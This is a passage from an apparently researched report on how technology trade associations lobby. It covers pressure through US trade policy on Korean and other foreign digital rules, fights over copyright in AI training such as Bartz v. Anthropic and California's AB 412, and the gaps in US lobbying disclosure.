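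On 18 August 2025, a week before a summit between the US and Korean presidents, six associations, including CCIA, SIIA and the US Chamber, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They cited the NTE as evidence and asked for six commitments from Korea (CCIA, 2025). The two governments announced a deal in November. The table compares the requests with the promises, taken from USTR's *The United States and Korea Agree to the Korea Strategic Trade* and Vepa's summary for the US Chamber.

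| What the associations asked for | What Korea promised |
|---|---|
| No platform laws that single out companies through "arbitrary thresholds" | No discrimination against US companies, and no "unnecessary barriers", in digital rules |
| Binding provisions to stop the KFTC from unduly targeting US companies | Due process in competition investigations |
| Permission to export detailed map data | Easier cross-border transfer of location data |
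| No rules requiring companies to store data in Korea, including for reinsurers | Easier transfer of reinsurance and personal data |
| Looser security rules for foreign cloud services | No specific promise |
| A delay to Korea's AI Act | No specific promise |

The associations' requests and the governments' commitments match most closely on platforms. The associations wanted Korea to avoid "singling out firms on the basis of arbitrary thresholds". The American and Korean governments committed to ensure that American companies "are not discriminated against and do not face unnecessary barriers". This commitment covers more subjects than the request, including fees that telecoms companies might charge large websites for traffic, but it is vaguer. It does not mention thresholds, and a Korean legislator and an American trade official could easily disagree about which barriers are necessary.

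Vepa called the terms "long-sought commitments". CCIA (2025) was more cautious and praised what the terms could achieve "if fully implemented". The associations cannot claim all the credit, because USTR had raised several of the same complaints before the letter, and 43 House Republicans had written to the administration about Korea's digital rules in July.

Korea's AI Act took effect in January 2026 despite the associations' request for a delay. But the government promised at least a year without fines, which gave developers some of the relief a delay would have given them. Korean startups had also complained about the law, so American pressure may not have been the main reason for the grace period.

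### After the deal

Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, had pledged the online platform law during his campaign. After the deal, Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that the government and ruling party would probably put it on hold. Instead, the National Assembly returned to one part of it, the Online Platform Fairness Act. The App Association, one of the six signers, complained to USTR that Korea had committed "not to advance such platform-specific regulations". The complaint overstates Korea's promise, since the deal's text leaves room for a platform law that treats everyone alike.

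An association's complaint can become evidence in someone else's trade case. In January 2026, two American investors in Coupang petitioned USTR for a Section 301 case. Coupang is a Seattle-based e-commerce company that does most of its business in Korea, where several agencies were investigating it over a data breach. The petition's *Table of Exhibits* lists filings by the US Chamber and the Consumer Technology Association, along with four past editions of the NTE. The investors withdrew the petition in March because USTR was starting broader investigations, according to MLex's *Coupang's US investors drop USTR petition, still pursue arbitration under FTA* (2026).

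USTR criticised the platform bills again in the 2026 NTE. It argued that rules that formally apply to every company may still burden global platforms more, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Points to Platform Law as Korea's Trade Barrier*. USTR also added a section on AI infrastructure, Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* reported. In May 2025, Korea's science ministry had allowed only Korean companies to bid in a tender for graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI. An official told Asia Business Daily that there were "specific circumstances" behind the decision.

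Cloud security rules also stayed on the list. Korea had promised nothing specific on them, and BSA (2026) had warned USTR in February that Korea was planning changes that could make access harder for American suppliers. But the associations made clear progress on maps. On 3 March, Korea conditionally approved Google's request to export detailed map data, 19 years after the company first asked.

By April, USTR's head, Jamieson Greer, was talking openly about enforcement. He wanted "outcomes" on digital rules from Korea, Australia and the EU, according to The Korea Times' *USTR seeks 'outcomes' on digital regulation with S. Korea, Australia, EU* (2026). Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Trade Representative* reported that he preferred negotiation but was ready to use trade tools if talks failed.

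The dispute was still open in late 2026. On 2 November, CCIA published its *Letter to USTR on Pending Korean Legislation*. The Korean news site iNews24 reported in *美 추가 관세 발표 임박⋯韓 '15% 상한' 지켜질까* (정, 2026) that American business groups had objected that month to the platform fairness bill, a telecommunications bill and a bill limiting food delivery app fees. The article also cited a Politico report that USTR was considering a Section 301 case on the digital rules of Korea, the EU and Australia.

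USTR may be able to act against Korea's digital rules without a separate digital case. *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity* (Lee, 2026) reports that under USTR's November proposal on factory capacity, the tariff on Korean goods could rise to 25% if Korea does not meet its commitments. If USTR counts Korea's promise on digital rules among those commitments, a vote in Seoul on delivery fees could lead to the higher tariff and raise the price of Korean cars in the United States.

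### The European Union, Canada and Brazil

In its October 2025 filing, CCIA complained that other countries were copying the EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for how the largest platforms must behave. Three months later, it added a section on AI rules in the EU, Brazil and India to its comments for the Special 301 report, a separate USTR review of intellectual property (CCIA, 2026).

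By July 2026, members of Congress wanted a Section 301 case against both European laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). On 24 July, President Trump said the administration was launching an investigation into the EU over fines on American technology companies (CBS News, 2026, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). The Politico report in November still described a digital case as under consideration, so the announcement may not have led to a formal investigation by then. Trump also threatened 100% tariffs on EU countries that plan new digital services taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).

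Balbontin and Nagrath (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, recommended a narrower approach in *Comments of ITIF*. They advised USTR to negotiate over the Digital Markets Act first, and to open a limited Section 301 case only if the talks failed.

CCIA credited the Trump administration with getting Canada, India, Pakistan and New Zealand to drop digital services taxes they had passed or proposed. CCIA also objects to Canada's rules on streaming content and on payments from online platforms to news publishers. The administration put Canada's Online Streaming Act on its agenda for the 2026 review of USMCA, according to *USTR Releases the President's 2026 Trade Policy Agenda*.

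In May 2026, Canada's broadcasting regulator raised the share of Canadian revenue that large streaming services must spend on local content from 5% to 15%. In June, after protests that Balbontin and Nagrath attribute largely to American interests, the government ordered the regulator to review the increase. It later promised CAD $600 million a year in federal money to replace the original 5%, so Canadian taxpayers would pay for what American companies had been paying for.

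A trade threat can also fail to stop a bill, as it did in Brazil. USTR opened a Section 301 case on Brazil's digital trade and electronic payment rules, among other matters, in July 2025, but a digital markets bill still went to Brazil's Congress that September. The Brazilian government estimates the bill would cover five to ten companies, and Balbontin and Nagrath say most of them are American.

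### Why companies leave this work to associations

A company that attacks a foreign law in its own name may later need a favour from the same government. Google spent years asking Korean officials for permission to export map data, and they could have refused again. In their August 2025 letter, the associations complained, without naming Google or Apple, that Korea "blocks American maps providers". The restrictions limited both companies' map services, and Korean officials surely knew which companies the associations meant. But Google could continue its application without having signed a demand for a trade concession.

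Toenshoff's theory is about customers and investors, but it also fits regulators, who can single out a company too. Coupang's experience suggests the risk is real. In December 2025, the Korea Times ran a headline in which a Korean lawmaker said that Coupang's lobbying in the United States could not block sanctions. Even the Section 301 petition came from investors, not Coupang. Axios' *U.S. investors sue South Korea over Coupang "discrimination"* (2026) reported that Neil Mehta, who founded one of the two investment firms and sits on Coupang's board, said he had acted independently of the company.

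Some associations are easier to trace to a company than others. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of the App Association's funding. The group describes its members as small app developers, but app store laws also directly affect Apple's business.

Associations had signed the letters, but this gave the companies little cover, because Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, evidently knew which ones to reassure. In July 2026, he visited Washington and told representatives of Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business and Qualcomm that Korea's digital rules did not discriminate. iNews24's *美 301조 후속조치 앞두고…여한구, 워싱턴서 '통상 외교전'* (박, 2026) says he also listened to their views.

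AI developers have sometimes made similar requests themselves. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would work with President Trump to push back against foreign governments that went after American companies. That March, OpenAI asked the White House to stop other countries from imposing their legal systems on American AI companies, mainly over copyright. Both statements were more general than the associations' filings. A developer can ask Washington for general help while an association names the Korean bill and the clause it wants removed. The August letter does not show which members, if any, asked for the delay to Korea's AI Act.

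### Do these rules discriminate?

The associations have a good case when a government openly favours its own companies. Korea's chip tender excluded foreign bidders, which American cloud companies could fairly call a trade barrier whatever the reason for it. A foreign company has no voters in the country, so trade policy is also one of the few ways it can object to such a rule.

Platform laws are harder to judge because they usually apply to any company above a certain size. In *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators*, Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim (2026) looked at enforcement instead of the wording of the law. They found that the KFTC's average penalty on American companies between 2016 and 2025 was 21 times its average for Korean ones, or three times when cases about abuse of a dominant position were excluded. A recent CCIA study adjusted for how much business companies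 do in Korea and still found penalties at four to seven times the Korean rate, according to a summary accompanying a CCIA press release (2026).

These figures justify a closer look, but they do not prove bias. American companies in Korea include some of the largest in the world, and a few huge cases, such as the $854 million fine Korea announced for Qualcomm in 2016, can raise an average. Penalties should also differ if the conduct differs. Korean regulators also punish local companies. The Coupang petition's own exhibits include reports of a $97 million fine on SK Telecom over a data leak and a fine on Naver for manipulating search results.

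The complaint is weaker for AI thresholds. In its Special 301 filing, CCIA (2026) objected to "discriminatory computational thresholds in South Korea", apparently referring to the extra duties that country's AI Act places on models trained with very large amounts of computing power. At first, most of the models that reach the threshold may be American. But California's SB 53 also uses such a threshold, and BSA asked the US Senate for a high one in July 2026. A test that associations accept in American law is not discriminatory just because another country adopts it.

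The evidence is also less independent than it looks. In the August letter, the six associations wrote that Korea's platform bills would affect $109 billion in revenue for American companies, citing in a footnote a post by CCIA on X. That figure is the revenue affected, not the revenue companies would lose. The House Judiciary Committee's report cites the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and ITIF. The Chamber has called the NTE "the obvious starting point" for studying unfair trade practices, while noting that it contains many of the business community's own complaints.

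### Trade deals and elected lawmakers

The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report*, calls the NTE "a value judgment" about which public policies matter. The group has counted nine jurisdictions whose digital competition laws or proposals USTR lists as barriers in the 2026 edition. It is also concerned about the treatment of AI laws such as the EU's AI Act. It objects that a legislature may pass such a law to protect consumers or competition, and that the cost to American exporters should not decide whether it can.

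Korea's case gives this objection some support. Voters elected a president who had promised a platform law, and the government then made a pledge to Washington that could limit it. Lee (2025), in *South Korea commits to non-discrimination pledge on digital rules*, thought the pledge could complicate the government's legislative plans. CSIS's *Where Sovereignty Meets Statecraft* describes worries in Seoul that Washington will treat regulatory decisions as grounds for punishment rather than as a sovereign government's choices. The National Assembly still revived the bill, so the pledge has constrained legislators but not bound them.

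Some of this process is public. Anyone can file comments for the NTE, and Public Citizen uses the same docket as CCIA. But the negotiations are private, and in their August letter the associations thanked the administration for consulting "stakeholders" during the talks with Korea. Groups that officials consult during negotiations can comment on a promise before the legislators affected by it have read it.

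Digital trade clauses can also limit American lawmakers. In October 2023, the Biden administration withdrew its support for proposals at the World Trade Organization on free data flows, data storage and source code, most of which the United States had put forward in 2019. It said Congress needed room to decide how to regulate large technology companies. The US Chamber and several technology associations protested that the decision would hurt American exporters and help China. Public Citizen and other critics of the industry welcomed the decision.

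In March 2024, the same administration dropped many digital rules from the NTE and said that governments have a right to regulate in the public interest. Associations had kept filing much the same complaints. After Trump returned to office, USTR again gave foreign digital rules much more attention. The filings seem to matter most when an administration already wants to act on them, because they give it a detailed list of laws and an estimate of what each one costs.

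## How do associations lobby for the use of copyrighted works in AI training?

Copyright law could stop AI developers from building models the way they do now. To train a model, a developer copies books, articles, pictures or recordings into a dataset, from which the model learns statistical patterns. Copyright owners have the exclusive right to reproduce their works, so copying them without permission is illegal unless an exception applies. Developers trained most, if not all, of the largest commercial language models on copyrighted material without permission, according to *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a disclosure bill.

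### Fair use and mining exceptions

In the United States, the main exception is fair use. Judges apply it case by case, weighing four factors from the Copyright Act.

| Factor | What it means for AI training |
|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Does the developer make something new, or a substitute for the original? |
| Nature of the work | Novels and songs usually get more protection than factual writing |
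| Amount used | Developers usually copy whole works |
| Effect on the market | Does the copying cost the owner sales or licence fees? |

Two judges in California ruled in 2025 that training language models on copyrighted books could be fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called such training "quintessentially transformative". He also allowed Anthropic to scan print books it had bought, but rejected its fair use defense for more than seven million copies it had earlier downloaded from pirate sites. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had presented no meaningful evidence that AI-written books would damage the market for theirs, though he thought authors with better evidence would often win.

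Many other countries have narrower exceptions instead of a general fair use rule. One such exception, for text and data mining, lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission. Britain's covers only non-commercial research, as the Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) explains. The European Union also allows commercial mining unless the rightsholder opts out, so a photographer who has never heard of the rule has in effect agreed to it. Developers value such exceptions because they know in advance what they may copy, while a developer relying on fair use in the United States may find out only after years in court.

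### Submissions and public campaigns

In 2023, the US Copyright Office asked for comments on AI, including how fair use applies to training data. In its submission, Chamber of Progress accepted that rightsholders were "understandably, vigilant" about new technology (Chamber of Progress, *AI Copyright Comment Period Closes at USCO*, 2023).

The group was much more alarmed two years later, when it wrote to Michael Kratsios, President Trump's lead science adviser, that AI companies could owe up to $1.5 trillion under the Copyright Act. It called this "an existential risk" and, according to a news report on Currier's blog, wanted the administration to treat training as fair use. US law caps damages without proof of harm at $150,000 per work, so $1.5 trillion would require the maximum award for ten million works. Anthropic was then preparing to settle *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, a thousandth of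 that sum.

The publishers' association Digital Content Next replied publicly to Chamber of Progress's letter. In *Chamber of Progress asks for blank check for big tech*, Pedigo (2025) wrote that the group's request would devalue publishers' content and weaken the market for licences. He also called the group "Google-backed", which readers of its letter might not have known.

Chamber of Progress has campaigned on the subject since June 2024, when it launched "Generate and Create" to defend fair use and show how AI "lowers barriers for producing art", as Cho reported in *Big Tech Launches Campaign to Defend AI Use* (2024). On the campaign's website, Generate & Create, the group features artists who work with AI and promises to protect fair use in courts and legislatures. The group usually looks for arguments that progressives might accept, and an artist who uses AI is more sympathetic than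 Amazon, Apple or Meta, all of which Cho named as members.

In October 2024, more than 10,500 creative professionals signed a statement against using creative works to train AI without a license. Adam Eisgrau, who runs Chamber of Progress' copyright work, replied in *Undermining Fair Use Would Hinder Creativity and Competition* (2024) that a licensing regime "would seriously compromise creativity, competition, and existing bedrock copyright law". It was early to call the law "bedrock", because no appeals court had yet decided whether AI training was fair use.

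### Briefs for Anthropic

Trade associations also file friend-of-the-court briefs, in which someone outside a lawsuit advises the judges. The TechNet (2025) brief in *Bartz*, filed on 7 August 2025, asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review Alsup's order letting three authors sue on behalf of millions of copyright owners. CCIA, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), the startup group Engine Advocacy, and the AI developer coalition AI Progress joined the brief.

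The five groups argued that copyright claims are too individual for a class action, because a court has to decide who owns each book, whether copying it was fair and how the copying affected its market. They also warned that the possible damages would force almost any company to settle, so appeals courts would never answer the important legal questions and investors would avoid AI. The groups said little about whether training is fair use and did not defend downloading pirated books.

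The groups pointed out that if seven million owners each won $150,000, Anthropic would owe about $1.05 trillion, more than Switzerland's annual output. But $150,000 is the maximum award, reserved for deliberate infringement. At the usual minimum of $750 per work, the total would be $5.25 billion.

Anthropic settled rather than go to trial, as the associations had predicted. Its weak position on piracy probably influenced the decision as well. The expected payment was around $3,000 per author, so the $1.5 billion settlement would cover about 500,000 payments, far fewer than seven million. In May 2026, the court was still asking questions about the settlement, including whether $320 million was too much for the authors' lawyers.

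NetChoice filed its own brief, arguing that the case also affected AI users' free speech rights. It warned that Alsup's order could become "a template for similar massive copyright classes", according to MediaPost's *Silicon Valley, Digital Rights Groups Back Anthropic In Battle With Authors*. Google and Meta, both NetChoice members, were defending their own copyright suits, so they had good reason to want Anthropic to win.

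Groups outside industry also supported Anthropic's appeal. Authors Alliance (2025), an authors' association that promotes wide access to their work, filed a brief with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), two library associations and the consumer group Public Knowledge. The Authors Guild (2025) and associations of thriller, romance and science fiction writers filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs.

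### What a brief reveals about its funding

The federal appeals rule that applied to these briefs required each filer to disclose whether a party's lawyers had written any of the brief and whether a party had given money to pay for it. The filer also had to name anyone else who had given money for that purpose, except its own members and lawyers.

TechNet and its partners declared that nobody "aside from Amici and their counsel" ("amici" are the filers) had paid for the *Bartz* brief. Their later declaration in the Pentagon case was weaker because it also made an exception for their members. However, the *Bartz* declaration did not rule out help from any ordinary dues that Anthropic paid, since dues are not intended for a particular brief.

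The groups also certified that no public company owned 10% or more of their stock, which reveals little about associations because they depend on dues rather than shareholders. The footnotes were more useful because TechNet, CCIA and AI Progress gave web addresses for their full membership lists. A judge could use these to check whether Anthropic was a member, but not how much it paid or whether it had asked for help.

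### A defeat for Ross

The ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* was less favourable to technology groups. Ross, a legal research startup, had trained a search tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of points of law in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. A Delaware judge rejected Ross's fair use defence in 2025, mainly because the startup wanted to compete with Westlaw. Ross appealed, and Law360 reported that law professors and technology groups filed nearly a dozen briefs supporting it.

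On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters, becoming the first American appeals court to decide whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* noted that the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI. A tool that sends lawyers to a rival's database replaces the original much more directly than a general chatbot does.

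Associations immediately disagreed about the ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, thought in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that its reasoning would extend beyond the case. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the judges for protecting the headnotes at all. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea, and there may be few ways to summarise a legal rule in one sentence.

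The next dispute is likely to be over Chhabria's point about markets. In *In re Mosaic*, a copyright case against the AI company Databricks, the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) argued that copyright exists to stop infringement, not creative competition. On this view, a novelist cannot complain that an AI model has made it easier for other people to write novels. But if the model was trained on the novelist's own books, a judge may reasonably ask whether its developer should have paid for them.

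### The fight over AB 412

Rightsholders need to know that a developer copied their work before they can sue. Bauer-Kahan's AB 412 in California would have let them ask developers whether they had. The June 2026 version gave developers 30 days to search their training data and list any of the owner's registered works they found. An owner who got no answer could sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater. The bill exempted models trained only on datasets that anyone could inspect for free, and models whose developers had licensed all the copyrighted works they used.

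The actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill with groups representing concept artists and voice actors. TechNet, CCIA, BSA, ITI, SIIA, Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. CCIA, whose members include Google and Amazon, said the bill would drive out small developers "while entrenching the largest players". CTA objected in a letter of 1 June that the bill would also cover AI that companies used only internally (CTA, 2026).

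The associations' best argument was about penalties. Each day of delay counted as a separate violation, so if 1,000 owners each waited an extra 30 days, a developer could owe $30 million without having infringed any copyright. Bauer-Kahan then agreed to give developers 30 days to correct a violation before an owner could sue.

Apart from some old sound recordings, the bill covered only works on file with the US Copyright Office. Few people register their comments, so the opponents were also wrong to warn that anyone who commented on a web page would own a copyright and could become a plaintiff.

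The opponents also claimed that federal copyright law preempted the bill. The Senate committee's staff doubted this, because the bill would not have stopped anyone from training on a work or made them pay for it. But they could not rule out a conflict with the wider purpose of federal law. EFF shared the associations' concern about preemption, and in a separate letter for EFF, Alajaji (2026) called the bill "A Solution in Search of a Problem" because copyright owners were already suing. That is true of large publishers and organised groups of authors, but an illustrator may not be able to afford a lawsuit just to find out whether they have grounds for one.

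The Assembly had passed the bill by 45 votes to 16. According to CalMatters' *AB 412*, a Senate committee held the bill without a vote on 13 August 2026. Holding a bill this way usually ends its chances for that session.

### When members own copyrights too

An association of AI developers can argue for broad training rights without upsetting its members. AI Progress, for instance, told the Ninth Circuit that it champions existing copyright law as essential to innovation. An association that also represents publishers has to be more careful, because some of its members sell the works that others want to copy.

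The coalition against AB 412 acknowledged in its letter that copyright laws affected its members in "diverse ways" and said it did not want to favour "one side over the other within our membership". It then focused its objections on cost, trade secrets and penalties. A publisher that licenses articles to AI developers, and perhaps trains its own models, could accept all of these objections and still believe that developers should pay for what they copy.

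SIIA has members on both sides of the issue, since it represents information companies and publishers as well as software firms. It opposed AB 412 and signed briefs with TechNet and CCIA supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute, but it did not join the TechNet brief in *Bartz*. The Pentagon case posed no risk to members that own copyrights, whereas a victory for Anthropic in *Bartz* could have made it harder for them to sue over their own works. SIIA may have been busy or not been asked to join, but its choices are consistent with its mixed membership.

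SIIA's members may have agreed only on opposing AB 412, so the association's opposition to the bill does not mean that its publishers consider AI training fair use. A legislator could easily assume that it does.

### Britain drops its preferred option

In December 2024, the British government began consulting on its preferred option, a copyright exception for text and data mining by commercial AI developers, with an opt-out for rightsholders. The consultation closed in February 2025 with 11,520 responses, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) recounts that the creative industries overwhelmingly rejected the plan and that Parliament required ministers to report on the subject.

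Hogan Lovells' *AI and copyright* reports that in January 2026 the technology and culture secretaries told a House of Lords committee that the government had been wrong to state a preference for an opt-out. In March, the committee questioned the technology industry's claims for a commercial exception and called weakening copyright a "poor bet", according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords urges UK government to protect IP against AI misuse*. On 18 March, the government confirmed that it no longer preferred an opt-out.

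Rightsholders have stopped the plan they disliked most, but the UK government has not chosen a replacement, and commercial developers still have no copyright exception. In August, the government told petitioners who wanted developers to disclose their training data that it would look at best practice as part of a wider review (Phelan, *Protect creators' rights*). In October, Caroline Dinenage, the chair of the Commons culture committee, wrote to ask which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright, and what the government was doing to help small creators license their work collectively (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

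### Australia rules out an exception, then reconsiders

In 2025, Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, listed a copyright exception for text and data mining as one of three options. The other two were making no change and making licensing easier, according to MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI*. The government ruled out the exception on 26 October. Bloomberg Law's *Australia Explores Copyright Law Changes to Meet AI Challenges* (2025) reported that the government asked an expert group to consider paid collective licensing instead.

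By July 2026, Anthropic and other AI companies were offering to invest billions of dollars in data centres if Australia let them train on local works, according to *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic reportedly also offered a pool of money for creators, as long as it could make overall deals through a simple system (*Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement*, AdNews, 2026). On 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no company should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control".

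The government's position looked less firm in September, when leaked proposals suggested that creators might have to opt out. Days later, ministers met senior executives from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the union for journalists and performers criticised the ministers for meeting them, according to VicNews' *Opt in to opt out?* (2026).

Rightsholders' associations from several countries joined the campaign against the proposals. On 19 October, the American publishers' group News Media Alliance (2026) and its allies wrote to Albanese to oppose a reported plan that would protect developers from lawsuits if they paid into a fund or signed a set number of deals. All 23 members of Britain's Creators' Rights Alliance sent their own letter three days later (*Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government*, 2026). In November, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which includes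 film and music groups, warned that the proposals could breach Australia's treaty obligations. Associations on both sides of the copyright dispute have therefore used trade policy arguments.

The government has been considering three systems, according to Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI*. Under a statutory licence, developers could use works without asking if they paid a set price. Under collective licensing, an organisation would negotiate for many owners at once. The third system would leave licensing voluntary.

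On 24 November, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid, but did not explain how (Bansal, 2026, *AI is learning from creators' work*). Four days earlier, the law firm Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic. Draft legislation is due in early 2027. Australia may therefore keep its promise not to create a text and data mining exception and still let developers train on works without each copyright owner's consent.

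### The rightsholders' case

Rightsholders lobby much as the technology industry does. They send joint letters, file briefs and run campaigns that feature individual artists more prominently than the large companies that also stand to gain. The Digital Creators Coalition says openly that it represents large businesses as well as individual creators, but its letter to Albanese shows no more about which members asked for it than a typical TechNet letter does.

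The two sides disagree mainly over whether a licensing market can work. Creators cite existing licensing deals as evidence that developers can pay, according to IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech's Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026). But a developer that can strike a deal with a newspaper group may struggle to find the owners of millions of old books. Meta tried to license books from several publishers, found it harder than expected and turned to pirate libraries, according to the ruling in *Kadrey*. Technology groups usually cite competition with China as a reason to relax the rules, but the Copyright Alliance argues that American works are a strategic advantage, and that treating all training as fair use would let China copy them for free.

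Rightsholders overstate their case when they call unlicensed training theft, because two judges have found that it can be fair use. Technology associations also overstate theirs when they call fair use an established protection for training. Judge Chhabria expected many developers to lose, and the Third Circuit has now ruled against one. The California committee's staff thought the cases depended too much on their facts for any blanket rule.

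### Companies that speak for themselves

AI developers have defended training on copyrighted works at least as boldly as their associations have. Anthropic argued in court that all its copying was fair use, including its copying of pirated books, which TechNet avoided defending in its brief. Meta made a similar argument about its own downloads. OpenAI said in January 2024 that it would be "impossible" to create useful models without copyrighted material. In March 2025 submissions on the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI called fair use a matter of national security, and Google asked for "balanced" copyright rules that would spare developers long negotiations with data owners.

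The companies have also made offers that their allies might not make. Anthropic was willing to pay into a fund in Australia, while Chamber of Progress opposed a licensing regime in the United States. The two positions are compatible because Australia has no general fair use rule and Anthropic needed a concession from the government. But an association that promised payment in one country would make it harder for its other members to refuse to pay in another.

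Copyright is a difficult case for Toenshoff's theory that companies leave unpopular positions to associations. AI developers have openly taken a position that is very unpopular with artists. Lawsuits explain part of this, because a company that authors have sued must answer in its own name, and an association can no longer make its position hard to trace. But OpenAI and Google chose to write to the White House about fair use, and Anthropic chose to lobby Australia. They probably thought access to training data was worth some bad publicity.

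The companies were much quieter about AB 412. The Senate committee listed around 40 opponents, including most of the main technology associations, but not OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. This fits the theory better. A developer can defend fair use as a principle, but publicly opposing a requirement to tell an illustrator whether it copied her drawings invites people to ask what it has copied. As with SB 53, however, the companies may have objected in private.

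## What do disclosure rules reveal about association lobbying, and what do they miss?

In California, legislative committees publish which groups support or oppose a bill, but not what each group spent on it. Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbyists report every quarter whom they work for, how much money is involved and which subjects they raise with officials, but they do not have to report what they asked for.

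### A lobbying report, line by line

On 17 July 2026, S-3 Group (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, reported on its work for NetChoice between April and June.

| Line | What S-3 Group entered | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Client | NetChoice | Which members wanted the lobbying |
| Income | $60,000 | How much went on each subject, and whose dues paid for it |
| Subjects | Antitrust, children's privacy, app stores, AI and Section 230, which shields websites from liability for users' posts | What NetChoice wanted on any of them |
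| Bills | Four, including the Kids Online Safety Act | Whether NetChoice supported or opposed them |
| Lobbyists | Four, with their former government jobs | Which of them worked on AI, since all four appear under every subject |
| Officials contacted | The House and the Senate | Which legislators, and how often |
| Affiliated organisations | Nothing | Whether any member helped direct the work |

AI appears last in a list of subjects, with no bill number. Someone who follows NetChoice could guess its view of most of these bills, but only from its testimony and lawsuits.

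A larger association's report is longer but no clearer about positions. For the same quarter, the US Chamber of Commerce's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists bills, regulations and draft laws by subject. Its aerospace entry includes the 2027 defence bill and "ITAR and export control issues" (ITAR is a set of rules on arms exports). Supporters of the three chip bills that ITI opposed wanted to attach them to the defence bill, but the entry doesn't show whether the Chamber lobbied on chips, or on which side.

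Some companies report even less. Dell, an ITI member, spent $1.62 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 but left the line for specific issues blank on its disclosure, according to Legis1's *Dell Technologies Lobbying Hits $1.62M in First Quarter, Disclosure Leaves Issues Blank* (2026). The law calls for those issues to be listed, with bill numbers "to the maximum extent practicable".

The reports are more useful when searched together. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) searched them for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and found that more than 3,500 people, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI issues in 2025. That is good evidence of widespread interest, though a lobbyist who mentioned AI once counts as much as one who worked on nothing else.

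Some lobbying falls below the threshold for reporting. According to *Compliance Webinar* (Gross, 2026), a lawyer's guide for lobbyists, an association with its own staff has to register only if at least one employee makes two or more lobbying contacts and spends at least 20% of their time on lobbying. A policy director who lobbies for half a day a week would not meet this test.

### When does an association have to name its members?

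To expose hidden backers, the Lobbying Disclosure Act requires a lobbyist's registration to name any organisation, other than the client, that both gives more than $5,000 in a quarter to fund the lobbying and "actively participates" in planning, supervising or controlling it.

If an association spends 40% of its dues on lobbying, a member would have to pay more than $50,000 a year for its share of the lobbying to exceed $5,000 a quarter. A startup that pays $10,000 a year could draft the association's letters without meeting the first condition. A company that pays $100,000 would meet it, but could avoid the second condition by leaving the planning to the association's staff.

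An association also doesn't have to name an active member that its website already lists as a member or contributor, as long as the lobbyist gives the address of the web page. This exception doesn't apply if the member plans, supervises or controls the lobbying "in whole or in major part".

The exception greatly weakens the rule. Until 2007, lobbyists had to name a funder only if it controlled the lobbying in whole or in major part. Congress then lowered the test to active participation, but an association can still use the old test if it publishes a membership list. Readers then see perhaps a hundred names and can't tell which members were active. The blank line in S-3 Group's report may mean that nobody met the test, or that NetChoice relies on its public list.

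### Following one company's dues

Tax law produces a better measure of what a company contributes. American companies can usually deduct association dues as a business expense, but not the part that pays for lobbying. The association must either give its members an estimate of that part or pay a tax on it.

If a company pays $200,000 in dues and the association spends 40% on lobbying, the company cannot deduct $80,000, which adds $16,800 to its tax bill at the federal corporate rate of 21%. The $80,000 figure is more informative than anything in the lobbying report because it can be traced to one member. But the association sends its estimate of the nondeductible share to members, not the public, and doesn't have to send one if it pays the tax itself. The figure also covers every bill the association worked on, so it doesn't show how much the company paid to oppose a particular one.

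Form 990, the public annual return of a tax-exempt organisation, shows a trade association's income from dues and its non-deductible spending on lobbying, so anyone can work out the share of dues that goes to lobbying. It also shows executives' pay and larger grants to other groups. Public copies have long left out the names of contributors, so they do not show who paid the dues. Since 2020 trade associations have not had to give those names even to the tax authorities, although they must keep a record.

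Tax returns and lobbying reports don't always match. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* (2021) lets some filers base their lobbying totals on tax figures, which also cover state lobbying and appeals to the public. Two associations that lobbied Congress equally could therefore report quite different totals.

### Spending in 2026

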